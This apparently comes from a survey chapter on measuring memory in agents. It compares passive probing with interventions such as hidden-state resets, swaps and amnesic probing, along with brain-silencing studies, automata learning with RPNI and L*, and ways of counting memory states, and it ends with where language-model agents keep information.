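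Simple linear probes often suffice. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained 1,350 recurrent networks on tasks for which the necessary memory states are known exactly. Linear classifiers could tell these states apart in well-trained networks. The researchers treated an LSTM's hidden state and cell state, the two vectors it carries between steps, as a single state. An analyst who reads or replaces only one of these vectors may miss part of the memory.

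A probe's accuracy can fall even if the agent has forgotten nothing. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) probes an agent that flies a drone and must sometimes hand over control temporarily. A probe trained on uninterrupted flights may do worse after an interruption because the information is gone, or because the network now encodes it differently. The paper therefore also uses a separate probe trained on the interrupted flights. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the information is still there.

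High accuracy can be misleading too, because the hidden state reflects the present as well as the past. In the memoryless agent that Déletang and colleagues tested, the hidden state depends on the wall beside the agent. Without a push, that wall nearly always matched the cue, so a probe could identify the starting floor about 99% of the time. The analyst can avoid this error by training and testing the probe on runs with randomised positions, where its accuracy for this agent would fall to 50%. Such a probe also helps to explain a failed push. If it can distinguish grass runs from sand runs when the agent is beside the same wall, the hidden state still contains the cue after the push, and the agent has trouble using it.

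A probe shows only that information is present in the hidden state, not that the agent uses it. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, which are both 1 after grass and 0 after sand, and the turn depends only on a. A probe can recover the cue perfectly from b, although b has no effect on anything. An agent that used b and ignored a would leave the same record of hidden states and turns. Probing is therefore passive, even though it requires access to the agent's internal state. To find out which number the turn depends on, the analyst has to give a and b different values.

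### Resetting the hidden state

In the simplest intervention, the analyst lets the agent see the cue, overwrites its hidden state, and lets it continue. If only the hidden state carried information about the cue, the agent's turn should no longer depend on the cue. The analyst has to test both cues, because an agent that always turns left after the overwrite will still be correct on every run with the grass cue, which calls for a left turn.

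The result can depend heavily on what the analyst writes in place of the hidden state. *μVLA* (2026) shows this for a robot controller that carries 64 memory vectors from step to step. In one task, RememberColor5, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps and an empty table for five more, and then has to choose the matching cube. The researchers ran 100 episodes in each condition, and in some they replaced the memory at every step. They had also trained a version of the controller with no memory. The figures are success rates:

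| Task | Version trained without memory | Memory intact | Memory replaced with random noise | Memory set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RememberColor5 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| TakeItBack | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

In RememberColor5, noise reduced the controller's performance to that of the version without memory, as one would expect if the noise erased the colour. In another test, the researchers froze the memory at its first state, which the network had formed while the cube was visible. The success rate was then 0.36, so that state evidently held some information about the colour.

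The TakeItBack results are harder to interpret. The version without memory succeeded in 87% of episodes, so losing information about the past can't by itself explain a fall from 99% to 21% or zero. The controller may have come to rely on its memory for things it could have seen in the current image, or the strange values may have disrupted the rest of its computation. In either case, the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much the robot remembers. The fall does show that the controller reads its memory while acting, as the researchers conclude from the noise test.

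### Exchanging hidden states between two runs

Exchanging hidden states avoids arbitrary replacement values, because each state comes from a real run. *StateSwap* (2026) uses this method on language models. It gives a model the same multiple-choice question under two framings, saves the model's internal state at a chosen range of layers under one framing, and writes it over the corresponding state under the other. The method changes nothing else directly, and the model then computes its answer as usual.

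For the maze agent, the procedure is:

1. Run the agent from a grass start and from a sand start, and save its complete hidden state midway in each run.
2. Resume the grass run with the hidden state from the sand run. Leave the agent's position and everything else in the maze unchanged.
3. Let the agent finish, and record which way it turns.
4. Do the same in the other direction, with a grass state in a sand run.
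5. As a control, repeat the exchange between different runs that began with the same cue.

If h_s is a state saved from a sand run and h_g is a state saved from another grass run, the comparison is

P(T = r | F = g, do(H = h_s)) against P(T = r | F = g, do(H = h_g))

where H is the hidden state, F the starting floor and T the turn. Both probabilities concern runs that began on grass, so a difference between them must come from the exchanged states.

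| Grass run with a sand state | Grass run with another grass state | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Turns right | Turns left | The hidden state carries the cue and determines the turn |
| Turns left | Turns left | Something that the analyst did not exchange determines the turn, such as the wall or an overlooked internal variable |
| Sometimes turns left and sometimes right | Turns left | The hidden state affects the turn, but something else does too |
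| Wanders or turns at random | Wanders or turns at random | The exchange disrupts the agent, so the test says nothing about the cue |

In a corridor one tile wide, the agent's view is the same after both cues. If the analyst replaces the agent's entire internal state with the state from the run with the other cue, the agent must behave as it did in that run. If it still follows its original cue, the analyst has overlooked an internal variable. The exchange is therefore mainly a check that the analyst has found everything the agent carries forward.

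In the wide corridor, exchanging internal states resembles pushing the agent. An agent in a grass run that is given the state from a sand run remembers sand and sees the left wall, as does an agent in a sand run that the analyst has pushed to the left wall. If the tiles are the same, the two runs should end the same way. The LSTM agent nearly always reached the correct end after such a push, so an exchange should send it to the right about as often.

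But a push rules out only the external carriers on the analyst's list. An exchange leaves the whole environment unchanged, so if the agent follows the new state, the analyst can conclude without listing external carriers that the information came from inside the agent. The analyst does need a complete list of internal variables, but for a program, this is usually easier to get than a complete list of external carriers.

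Exchanges can also show what happened in a failed push. The analyst pushes the agent to the right wall after a grass start, waits until the agent has seen the wall, and saves its hidden state. The analyst then puts this state into another run, with the agent in the middle of the corridor, where it sees neither wall. If the agent goes left, the memory of grass survived the push. If it goes right, the analyst can repeat the test with a state saved just before the push. A left turn in the second test would suggest that the sight of the wall overwrote the memory.

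### Removing only the cue

A reset or a complete exchange replaces everything in the hidden state, including information about the agent's speed or its last move. To study the cue alone, an analyst can try to remove it and keep the rest. Let w be the average hidden state after grass minus the average after sand. The analyst replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

This removes the part of h along w, which makes the two averages equal. The method can miss information that the network doesn't store as a difference between the averages. If a number in the hidden state is +1 or −1 equally often after grass, and 0 after sand, both averages are 0 and the method subtracts nothing. But any part of the network that responds to the number's absolute value can still distinguish grass from sand.

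In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, a language model, to test whether it uses the information that probes find in it. They trained a probe to recover a grammatical property of a word, removed the directions that the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict the word.

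Probes identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, the task it was trained on, removal lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. BERT therefore made little use of this information at that stage, even though probes could read it easily. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may use it.

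Removing other properties did far more damage, but some of that damage came from removing so many directions. To remove a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, Elazar and colleagues took 738 directions out of BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it, to 12%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with more precise methods. Mean projection subtracts differences between averages, as in the formula above, and takes out one direction per class. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear probe could use. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any removal, and the table shows it afterwards, in per cent:

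| Information removed | Original method | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 |

For two of the three properties, the original method did less damage than removing random directions, so those tests gave no evidence that BERT uses the information. The newer methods do give such evidence, but the effects are much smaller. An analyst who removes a cue from an agent's memory should also use random removal as a control, because otherwise a drop in performance may only reflect how much was removed.

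Removal is also a less specific test than an exchange. An agent that has lost the cue should turn at random, but so might an agent the analyst has damaged in some other way. After an exchange, an agent with internal memory should reliably turn to the wrong side for its own run, which general damage is unlikely to cause.

### Recent tests of probes by intervention

Later work has found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, changing the internal vectors for image regions that contained objects affected the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from those vectors, but changing them had no effect. The paper suggests that by then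 the network has already passed the count on to the vector that produces the answer. Similarly, a maze agent that has already committed to a turn could still have the cue in its hidden state, but exchanging that information would no longer change the turn.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies the comparison to a probe that reads from a language model's activity whether a statement is true. The researchers split the activity into many features, then ranked them by how much the probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that ranked highly on both lists reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. For equally large sets, the figure was 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for features chosen at random. Switching off the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's reading.

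An intervention can change what a probe reads without changing what the agent does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game-playing agent whose planned route a probe can read from its cell state. When the researchers added the pattern for "never" at chosen squares, the probe read out a different route. The agent's moves must also change to show that it uses the plan.

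An intervention doesn't always give a usable result. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies language models that reason in writing before they answer, and a probe that seems to detect the answer early. The researchers first pushed the model's internal state in the direction that the probe associated with a different answer. One of their checks on the apparatus failed, so they drew no conclusion, following rules they had set in advance. In a second, exploratory test, they swapped part of the state. This strongly affected which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The swapped signal seems to control the next mention but have little effect on the final choice, though the researchers point out that their probe may have missed part of what determines the answer.

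### States the network never produces

All these interventions may put the network in a hidden state that it never reaches by itself, in which case its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* and found that each produced internal states outside the network's usual range.

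Any exchange that replaces only part of a hidden state can produce an unnatural state, even if both original states are natural. For example, suppose a network's natural states, described by two numbers, fill a disc of radius r around (0, 0). The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc.

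Grant and colleagues also show how an unnatural state can appear to confirm a false explanation. Their example is a small network that answers "A" if any of three units is active. States of type A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and states of type B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). An analyst adds the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers "A", as the analyst predicted. But the only active unit is one that calculates

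x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

and becomes active when the result is above zero. For the four natural states, the result is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so this unit is never active in normal operation. The analyst has produced the right answer by a route that the network doesn't use.

The effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the altered network gives the expected answer in some contexts but gives a third answer, "C", in others where it normally would not, so an analyst who tested only a few contexts might miss the change.

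Some unnatural changes to the hidden state are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the result, however strange the new state is. Whether an unnatural change is a problem also depends on the claim being tested. The noise test on the robot controller supports the claim that the controller reads its memory, but not a claim about how it uses the colour.

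The objection is strongest for noise, zeros and removal, which can all create hidden states that no run would produce. It is weaker for a complete exchange because the new state comes from a real run, although it may not match the agent's surroundings. A push has the same limitation. If the analyst wants to erase the cue rather than replace it, a state from a randomly chosen run at the same step is better than zeros, because it gives no information about the agent's own cue but stays within the network's normal range.

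Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which part of the state to exchange. They add a penalty when the altered state is far from natural states with the same intended content. In a simulated test, this reduced the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the interventions less accurate. They warn that smaller distances make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out. They also recommend that researchers report how far their altered states depart from natural ones and test whether the effects depend on context.

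### Silencing parts of the brain

Neuroscientists have compared recording brain activity with silencing it in tasks that depend on earlier events. In *Posterior parietal cortex represents sensory stimulus history*, a preprint that *Nature* published under a slightly different title in 2018, Akrami, Kopec and colleagues trained rats to compare two sounds separated by a delay. Irrelevant sounds from earlier trials influenced the rats' judgements. Earlier theories held that the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, supports the working memory that the task requires. If so, silencing it should have made the rats worse at comparing the sounds.

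The rats got better instead, because sounds from earlier trials influenced them less. Consistent with this, recordings showed that neurons in this area carried far more information about sounds from earlier trials than about those in the current one. The improvement is more convincing than a decline would have been, because damage or an unnatural brain state could easily make a rat perform worse but would be unlikely to improve its performance by weakening one particular influence.

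The timing of an intervention can matter as much as its location. Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2017), in *History-based action selection bias in posterior parietal cortex*, silenced that area in mice whose choices depended on earlier choices and their outcomes. Silencing it between trials weakened this dependence, but silencing it only during trials did not.

Brain recordings can also pick up traces outside the brain, just as a probe can pick up the wall beside an agent. *Mesoscale functional architecture in medial posterior parietal cortex* considers whether "history neurons" in mice, whose activity reflects the previous choice, might only sense the animal's posture. The tail's position still differed from normal several seconds after a response, and could have helped the mouse make its next choice. Silencing these neurons would not by itself show where the information was stored, because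 a mouse may need neurons that sense posture to use a memory stored in its body.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, found that recording and silencing neurons gave conflicting results. Two monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving and answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.70 in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and only 0.54 in the middle temporal area (MT). Yet silencing MT with a drug reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP the same way reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant over 21 sessions.

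Recordings confirmed that the drug had silenced the neurons in LIP, and the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often in a separate task where they could look at either one. Katz and colleagues conclude that LIP's decision signals don't appear to be critical for these judgements and may reflect processes elsewhere. They looked for signs that other areas had taken over, and found none within or across sessions.

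In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find such signs. They silenced about 1.5 times as much of LIP as the earlier study had, in one hemisphere of four monkeys, and followed the effect from trial to trial. Over the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often than before. In most sessions, this bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received the same drug as in the earlier study, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

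An average over a whole session could therefore hide a real effect. The two studies differed in task, display and volume of tissue, so the newer one doesn't explain exactly why Katz and colleagues found so little effect. But it shows that an area can contribute to a decision without being indispensable.

### When a second copy takes over

The same problem can arise without the network relearning anything. Suppose an agent stores the cue in two numbers, each +1 after grass and −1 after sand. It turns left if their sum is positive, turns right if it is negative, and flips a fair coin if it is zero.

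| Change to the hidden state | Turns that match the agent's own cue |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Set one number to zero | 100% |
| Set both numbers to zero | 50% |
| Replace one number with its value from a run with the other cue | 50% |
| Replace both numbers with their values from a run with the other cue | 0% |

An analyst who set each of the two numbers to zero in turn would find no effect and might conclude that neither stores the cue. Replacing one number with its opposite reveals its influence, because the two copies then conflict. This test would fail with three equal copies, because the two unchanged ones would override the third.

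To be sure of finding every copy by removal, an analyst would have to test combinations of variables as well as single ones. Ten candidate variables have 1,023 possible combinations, and hidden states often contain hundreds of variables. Exchanging the whole hidden state is therefore the best first step. If that changes the turn, the analyst can exchange smaller and smaller parts to find where the information is.

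The second copy can also be outside the agent. In the wide corridor, an agent that normally relies on its memory might use the nearest wall after a reset and still turn the right way. The analyst would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that the agent did not use its hidden state. To avoid this, the analyst can reset the hidden state in a random half of the runs and, independently, move the agent to a randomly chosen wall. If the turn follows the cue when the hidden state is intact and follows the wall after a reset, the agent has internal memory and uses the wall as a backup.

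## Counting memory states from logs and from queries

If an agent's observations and actions come from short lists, and it always responds to the same history in the same way, an analyst can go beyond detecting memory and try to recover the whole agent as a finite-state machine, including the exact number of its memory states. *A research agenda for active automata learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of such methods to the 1970s. The most exact comparisons of passive observation and intervention come from this field, because both approaches produce the same kind of answer and researchers often know the true machine.

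### When two histories lead to the same state

The usual model is a *Mealy machine*, which has a finite set of states and starts in one of them. After each input, it gives an output and moves to a state, possibly the same one. For an agent, the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions. Pferscher and Aichernig (2022), in *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning*, call two machines equivalent if no sequence of inputs makes their outputs differ.

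The same idea defines a memory state. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the agent would respond identically to every sequence of inputs that could follow them. This rule sorts all possible histories into groups, one for each state. For a deterministic agent, the number of states equals the memory capacity that Memory Lens bounds from below, as long as the capacity also covers every possible input.

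Consider an agent for the narrow T-shaped maze that goes by the first cue it sees and ignores any later ones. If it reaches the junction without having seen a cue, it turns left. Each cell gives its action and its next state:

| State | Sees grass | Sees sand | Sees the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (no cue yet) | forward, to G | forward, to S | left, stays in N |
| G (grass came first) | forward, stays in G | forward, stays in G | left, stays in G |
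| S (sand came first) | forward, stays in S | forward, stays in S | right, stays in S |

The junction alone is enough to distinguish S from the other two states. The agent responds to any single input the same way in N as in G, so only a longer sequence can distinguish those two. If the agent sees sand and then the junction, it turns right if it started in N and left if it started in G.

In the ordinary maze, every run has one cue and then the junction. The agent never sees sand after grass, so its usual inputs never reveal the difference between N and G.

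### Merging states in a record

RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) is a widely used passive algorithm. It arranges the record as a tree with one node for each distinct beginning of a run, and then merges nodes unless the record shows that they behave differently. The ordinary maze produces only two kinds of run:

- grass, junction: forward, left
- sand, junction: forward, right

The tree has five nodes: the start, "grass", "sand", and the end of each run. RPNI processes them from the shortest history to the longest.

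1. It compares "grass" with the start. The agent turned left at the junction after grass, but the record doesn't show what it does at a junction before any cue. Nothing contradicts a merge, so the two nodes become a single state, A.
2. It compares "sand" with A. The agent turned right at the junction after sand, whereas A turns left there. The merge fails, and "sand" becomes a separate state, B.
3. It compares the two end nodes with A. Neither has any later steps that could conflict, so both join A.

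The resulting machine has two states and reproduces every recorded run, but it wrongly predicts that the agent will turn right after seeing grass and then sand. Adding any number of runs of the same two kinds would produce the same tree and the same error.

Adding a run with grass, sand and the junction does not correct the count. RPNI then keeps the start separate from "grass" but merges it with "sand", because the record still has no run that reaches the junction without a cue. When such a run is added too, RPNI finds three states. Three transitions are still wrong, since the machine returns to N when it reads sand in G, or the junction in G or S. Correcting them requires runs that continue past each of these points.

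A *characteristic sample* is a data set sufficient for a particular algorithm to identify a particular machine. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) calls a class of machines efficiently identified if such samples grow only polynomially with the size of the machine and both the sample and the machine can be computed in polynomial time. For this kind of coverage, the record must contain runs that reach every state, take every transition and then reveal where the transition led.

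### Asking the agent

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, chooses the agent's inputs itself and uses two kinds of query. In an *output query*, it gives the agent an input sequence and observes the response. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a machine, and a teacher either confirms that the machine is correct or provides a *counterexample*, an input sequence on which the machine and the agent differ.

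Each output query is an intervention on what the agent observes. Pferscher and Aichernig note that L* must also be able to reset the system to its initial state. Resetting is easy for most programs but not for an animal.

The version of L* for Mealy machines, applied here to the maze agent, keeps a table. Each row is a history, each column is a sequence of inputs to try after that history, and each cell holds the agent's last action in response to that sequence.

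1. It starts with the empty history and tries grass, sand and the junction. The answers are forward, forward and left.
2. It extends the history by one input at a time. The rows for "grass" and "junction" match the first row, but after "sand" the agent turns right at the junction. L* therefore adds "sand" as a second state.
3. It extends "sand" by each input. All three rows match the row for "sand", so every transition now leads to a known state.
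4. It proposes a machine with two states. The teacher replies with the counterexample grass, sand, junction, for which the machine predicts a right turn and the agent turns left.
5. L* adds the counterexample and its beginnings to the table. The empty history and "grass" still have identical rows, but adding sand to each leads to different turns at the junction. L* therefore adds "sand, then junction" as a new column.

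The new column separates N from G:

| History | Grass | Sand | Junction | Sand, then junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | forward | forward | left | right |
| Grass | forward | forward | left | left |
| Sand | forward | forward | right | right |

Every other row in the table now matches one of these three, and the resulting machine is correct.

L* also found only two states until the teacher intervened. An analyst who can choose the inputs must still choose a sequence that exposes the missing distinction.

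### How hard the two problems are

Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine consistent with a given record is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the record. *Human in the Loop* (2017) describes both exact solutions and faster state-merging methods. RPNI, one of the state-merging methods, is fast because it never undoes a merge, but an early mistake can leave the resulting machine with too many states.

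Suppose that the record of the maze agent contains these five runs:

| Observations before the junction | Turn |
|---|---|
| None | left |
| Grass, sand | left |
| Sand, sand | right |
| Sand, sand, sand | right |
| Grass, sand, sand, sand, sand | left |

RPNI again begins by merging "grass" with the start, because no run directly contradicts this. After that merge, it can't use the first cue to explain the turns. One sand tile seems to lead to a left turn, two or three to a right turn, and four to a left turn. RPNI ends up with four states that partly count sand tiles, although the agent has three states and doesn't count anything. A passive count can therefore be too high or too low, so it isn't a lower bound, unlike the count from Memory Lens.

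L* avoids this search because it can query for the observations it needs. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, so learning an agent with n states takes at most n − 1 counterexamples. In Angluin's original version, the number of output queries is at most proportional to k m n², where k is the number of different inputs and m is the length of the longest counterexample. The bound assumes a teacher that always finds a counterexample if there is one.

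### Replacing the teacher with tests

Nobody can act as this teacher for an agent of unknown design, so in practice the analyst tests the proposed machine on a finite set of input sequences and accepts it if all its outputs match the agent's. *Benchmarking Combinations of Learning and Testing Algorithms for Active Automata Learning* distinguishes tests that gather knowledge about a system from tests that try to falsify a proposed machine. Different algorithms choose the two kinds of test.

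For the maze agent, a random sequence of three inputs has a 1 in 27 chance of being the counterexample grass, sand, junction, so a hundred such tests would miss it about 2% of the time. If an agent changes its behaviour only after one particular sequence of ten inputs, a random sequence of that length has a 1 in 59,049 chance of triggering the change.

Edward Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) showed that no finite experiment on a machine can rule out every alternative machine. If the longest test has m inputs, an agent could behave as predicted for m steps and differently afterwards, so queries can miss states, as logs can.

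A limit on the number of states removes this difficulty. Suppose the analyst knows that the agent has at most e more states than the proposed machine. The W-method, a standard test set, brings the machine to each of its states, applies every sequence of up to e + 1 inputs, and then applies inputs that tell the states apart. If the agent passes every test, the proposed machine is correct. For the two-state proposal and a limit of three states, this takes 2 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 26 tests, one of which is the sequence grass, sand, junction.

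Each possible extra state multiplies the number of tests needed by roughly the number of inputs, so an agent with 11 inputs needs about 1,300 times as many tests to allow for three more states.

Testing usually dominates the cost in practice too. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) gives the number of inputs needed to learn models of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, as implemented in several versions of two software libraries. Each model has 11 possible inputs:

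| Implementation | States | Inputs for learning | Inputs for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| mbedTLS 2.7.8 | 6 | 603 | 2,681 |
| OpenSSL 0.9.8zh | 11 | 1,109 | 71,365 |
| OpenSSL 0.9.8y | 14 | 1,560 | 130,666 |
| OpenSSL 0.9.7d | 14 | 1,629 | 1,796,151 |

For the last of these, testing took about 1,100 times as many inputs as learning. The two OpenSSL models with 14 states needed similar amounts of learning but very different amounts of testing, so the number of states alone doesn't determine how much testing a model needs.

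### Measured comparisons

In *Active vs. Passive*, Aichernig, Muškardin and Pferscher (2022) compared active and passive learning on network protocols. They had found in earlier work on Bluetooth that interacting with the device is a bottleneck in active learning, which makes learning from existing data attractive.

Pferscher and Aichernig conclude that a randomly generated data set must be much larger than one from active learning to cover the same behaviour. RPNI, the merging algorithm, finds the correct machine whenever the record contains a characteristic sample for it, so the algorithm itself isn't the obstacle.

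*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) tested L* and RPNI on more than 100 machines from SYNTCOMP, a competition for software that builds controllers from specifications. RPNI received between 5,000 and 30,000 runs of 20 steps each. L* searched for counterexamples with random input sequences. The paper scored each learned machine by generating 1,000 runs from it and calculating the percentage that the original machine would accept. L* scored 100% on 77.3% of the benchmarks and RPNI on 56.0%.

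These benchmarks show how much the results varied:

| Benchmark | L* accuracy | L* queries | RPNI best accuracy | Runs given to RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| example10 | 100% | 959 | 6.7% | 15,000 |
| KitchenTimerV3 | 100% | 11,775 | 93.5% | 30,000 |
| ordered-visits-real | 100% | 266,715 | 100% | 5,000 |
| thermostat-F-real | 0% | not given | 100% | 5,000 |

On KitchenTimerV3, the passive result improved unevenly with more data. RPNI's accuracy was 28.6% with 15,000 runs, 13.9% with 20,000, 35.6% with 25,000 and 93.5% with 30,000. An analyst who stopped at 20,000 runs because accuracy had fallen would have missed a large improvement.

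RPNI scored 100% on at least eleven benchmarks for which the table lists L* at zero. Most of these have no query count for L*, which suggests that it ran out of time, since Fishell and colleagues marked timed-out trials as failures. L* also scored slightly below 100% on some benchmarks it finished. On one, it made more than a million queries and reached 96.3%, presumably because the random tests had missed a counterexample.

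The accuracy score is a poor guide to the number of memory states. It is computed on runs sampled from the learned machine, so failing to learn some of the original's behaviour doesn't lower the score. A machine can also score 100% with a state missing if the sequence that would reveal it rarely occurs in 20 random steps.

These passive learners also had better data than someone recording an agent's ordinary behaviour. Fishell and colleagues generated the runs by choosing random transitions through the true machine, and the random runs in *Active vs. Passive* didn't come from ordinary use either. Both studies mainly compare inputs chosen at random in advance with inputs chosen in response to earlier answers. The inputs in a record from the ordinary maze are chosen in neither way.

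For the same reason, passive learning can be a good choice if someone has already varied the inputs. *Fuzzers*, for example, are programs that send unusual or malformed messages to software to find faults. *Uses of Active and Passive Learning in Stateful Fuzzing* (2024) argues that a passive learner using a fuzzer's records can approximate a system's states much faster than an active learner, and perhaps in more detail, because active learners usually send only well-formed messages. How well this works depends on the fuzzer.

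Active learners restrict their inputs to keep the number of queries manageable. Pferscher and Aichernig use a *mapper*, a component that translates a small set of abstract inputs into real Bluetooth messages. An analyst studying an agent that sees images would need a similar component, in which one input stands for many views of a junction. L* would then miss any memory that depends on differences between those views.

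### States defined over all possible inputs

Many agents act partly at random, so an analyst has to compare probabilities instead of single outputs. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends the definition of a state to such systems. Two histories of inputs and outputs are equivalent if, for every sequence of future inputs, they give the same probabilities for all future outputs. Each group of equivalent histories is one state of a model called the *ε-transducer*.

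The *global ε-machine* puts two histories in the same state when they give the same joint probabilities for future inputs and outputs. It therefore describes the agent together with one particular source of inputs, and it can have more or fewer states than the agent alone.

For example, one of their systems outputs 1 only if its current and previous inputs are both 0. It has two states because it must remember the previous input. If every input is 1, it stays in the same state forever, and the joint process needs only one state. An agent that copies its input needs no memory, so its ε-transducer has one state. But if its inputs alternate between 0 and 1, predicting the joint process takes two states, because the surroundings need one for each possible next input.

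Barnett and Crutchfield measure how much memory a system uses by the entropy of its states under a given input process. For the system that remembers its previous input, the entropy is zero bits if the input is always 1, and one bit if each input is a fair coin flip. To get a number that doesn't depend on a particular input process, they take the highest value over all possible input processes, which is one bit for this system.

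A record of one input process does not generally determine the ε-transducer. Barnett and Crutchfield point out that infinitely many systems can turn the same random input process into the same output process. Knowing which outputs went with which inputs narrows the possibilities, but the record doesn't show how the system would respond to inputs that never occur. An agent's inputs also depend on its own actions. Barnett and Crutchfield suggest modelling this loop as two connected ε-transducers, one for the agent and one for its environment.

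Private randomness complicates the count in a different way. Another of their systems has two internal states, A and B. In state A, it copies its input, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it is equally likely to copy its input and stay in B or to reverse its input and return to A. An observer who sees a reversal knows that the system is now in A. The probability that it is still in A is 1/2 after one copied input, 1/3 after two, and 1/4 after three.

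Each additional copied input changes the probability of a reversal at the next step, so the ε-transducer has infinitely many states even though the system has only two. Memory capacity as defined in Memory Lens is also infinite here, because no fixed update rule with finitely many states can reproduce this behaviour exactly. An observer can therefore need many more states to predict an agent with private randomness than the agent itself has.

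### Small recurrent networks fitted to choices

Animals' choices are too variable for RPNI, and an experimenter can't reset an animal to run L*. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) estimate the number of memory variables, rather than states, from passive observation. They train recurrent networks of different sizes to predict an individual's choices from earlier events in the task. If a network with two units predicts new choices as well as larger networks do, two variables are enough to summarise the history for predicting choices.

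In six tasks where animals or people learned from rewards, networks with one to four units often predicted choices more accurately than standard psychological models did, and as accurately as larger networks. In a choice between two options, for instance, one unit could store how much better one option had recently been than the other.

A count of variables differs from a count of states because each unit holds a continuous number and can distinguish many histories. A two-unit network may therefore have far more than four memory states. The estimate also depends on the task and the amount of data. A variable that affects choices only in situations the task never creates will not improve the predictions, and a weak influence may go unnoticed in a short record. The estimate can also be too high, because a network may use a unit to track a slow drift in the animal's motivation.

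A network can predict a system's behaviour accurately without necessarily representing memory as that system does. Fishell and colleagues trained a neural network on a benchmark called collector_v2 until it predicted every output correctly in all the test runs. They then plotted the network's internal states along the two directions of greatest variation, and found that the internal states for different states of the original machine overlapped. The network's clusters matched the true states with a score of 0.414, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The states may still have been separate in other directions, where a linear probe like those of Muškardin and colleagues could have found them. But an analyst who counted the visible clusters would have got the wrong number of memory states.

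## Measuring memory in language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, a program that lets the model act. The scaffold sends the model a text, called the *context*, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. One task can take dozens of rounds, so late actions often depend on something the agent read much earlier.

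### Where the information can be

Such an agent can keep information about its past in four places. A transcript, which logs its messages, actions and their results, covers them unevenly:

| Place | How information gets there | What a transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | The scaffold adds the model's replies and the results of its actions | The messages, but not always the exact text the model received |
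| Notes and files | The agent writes them | Writing and reading, if they go through logged commands |
| Retrieval store | The agent or the scaffold saves entries, and a search later returns some of them | Queries and results, if the scaffold logs them |
| Activations, the network's internal variables | The model computes them while it processes text | Nothing |

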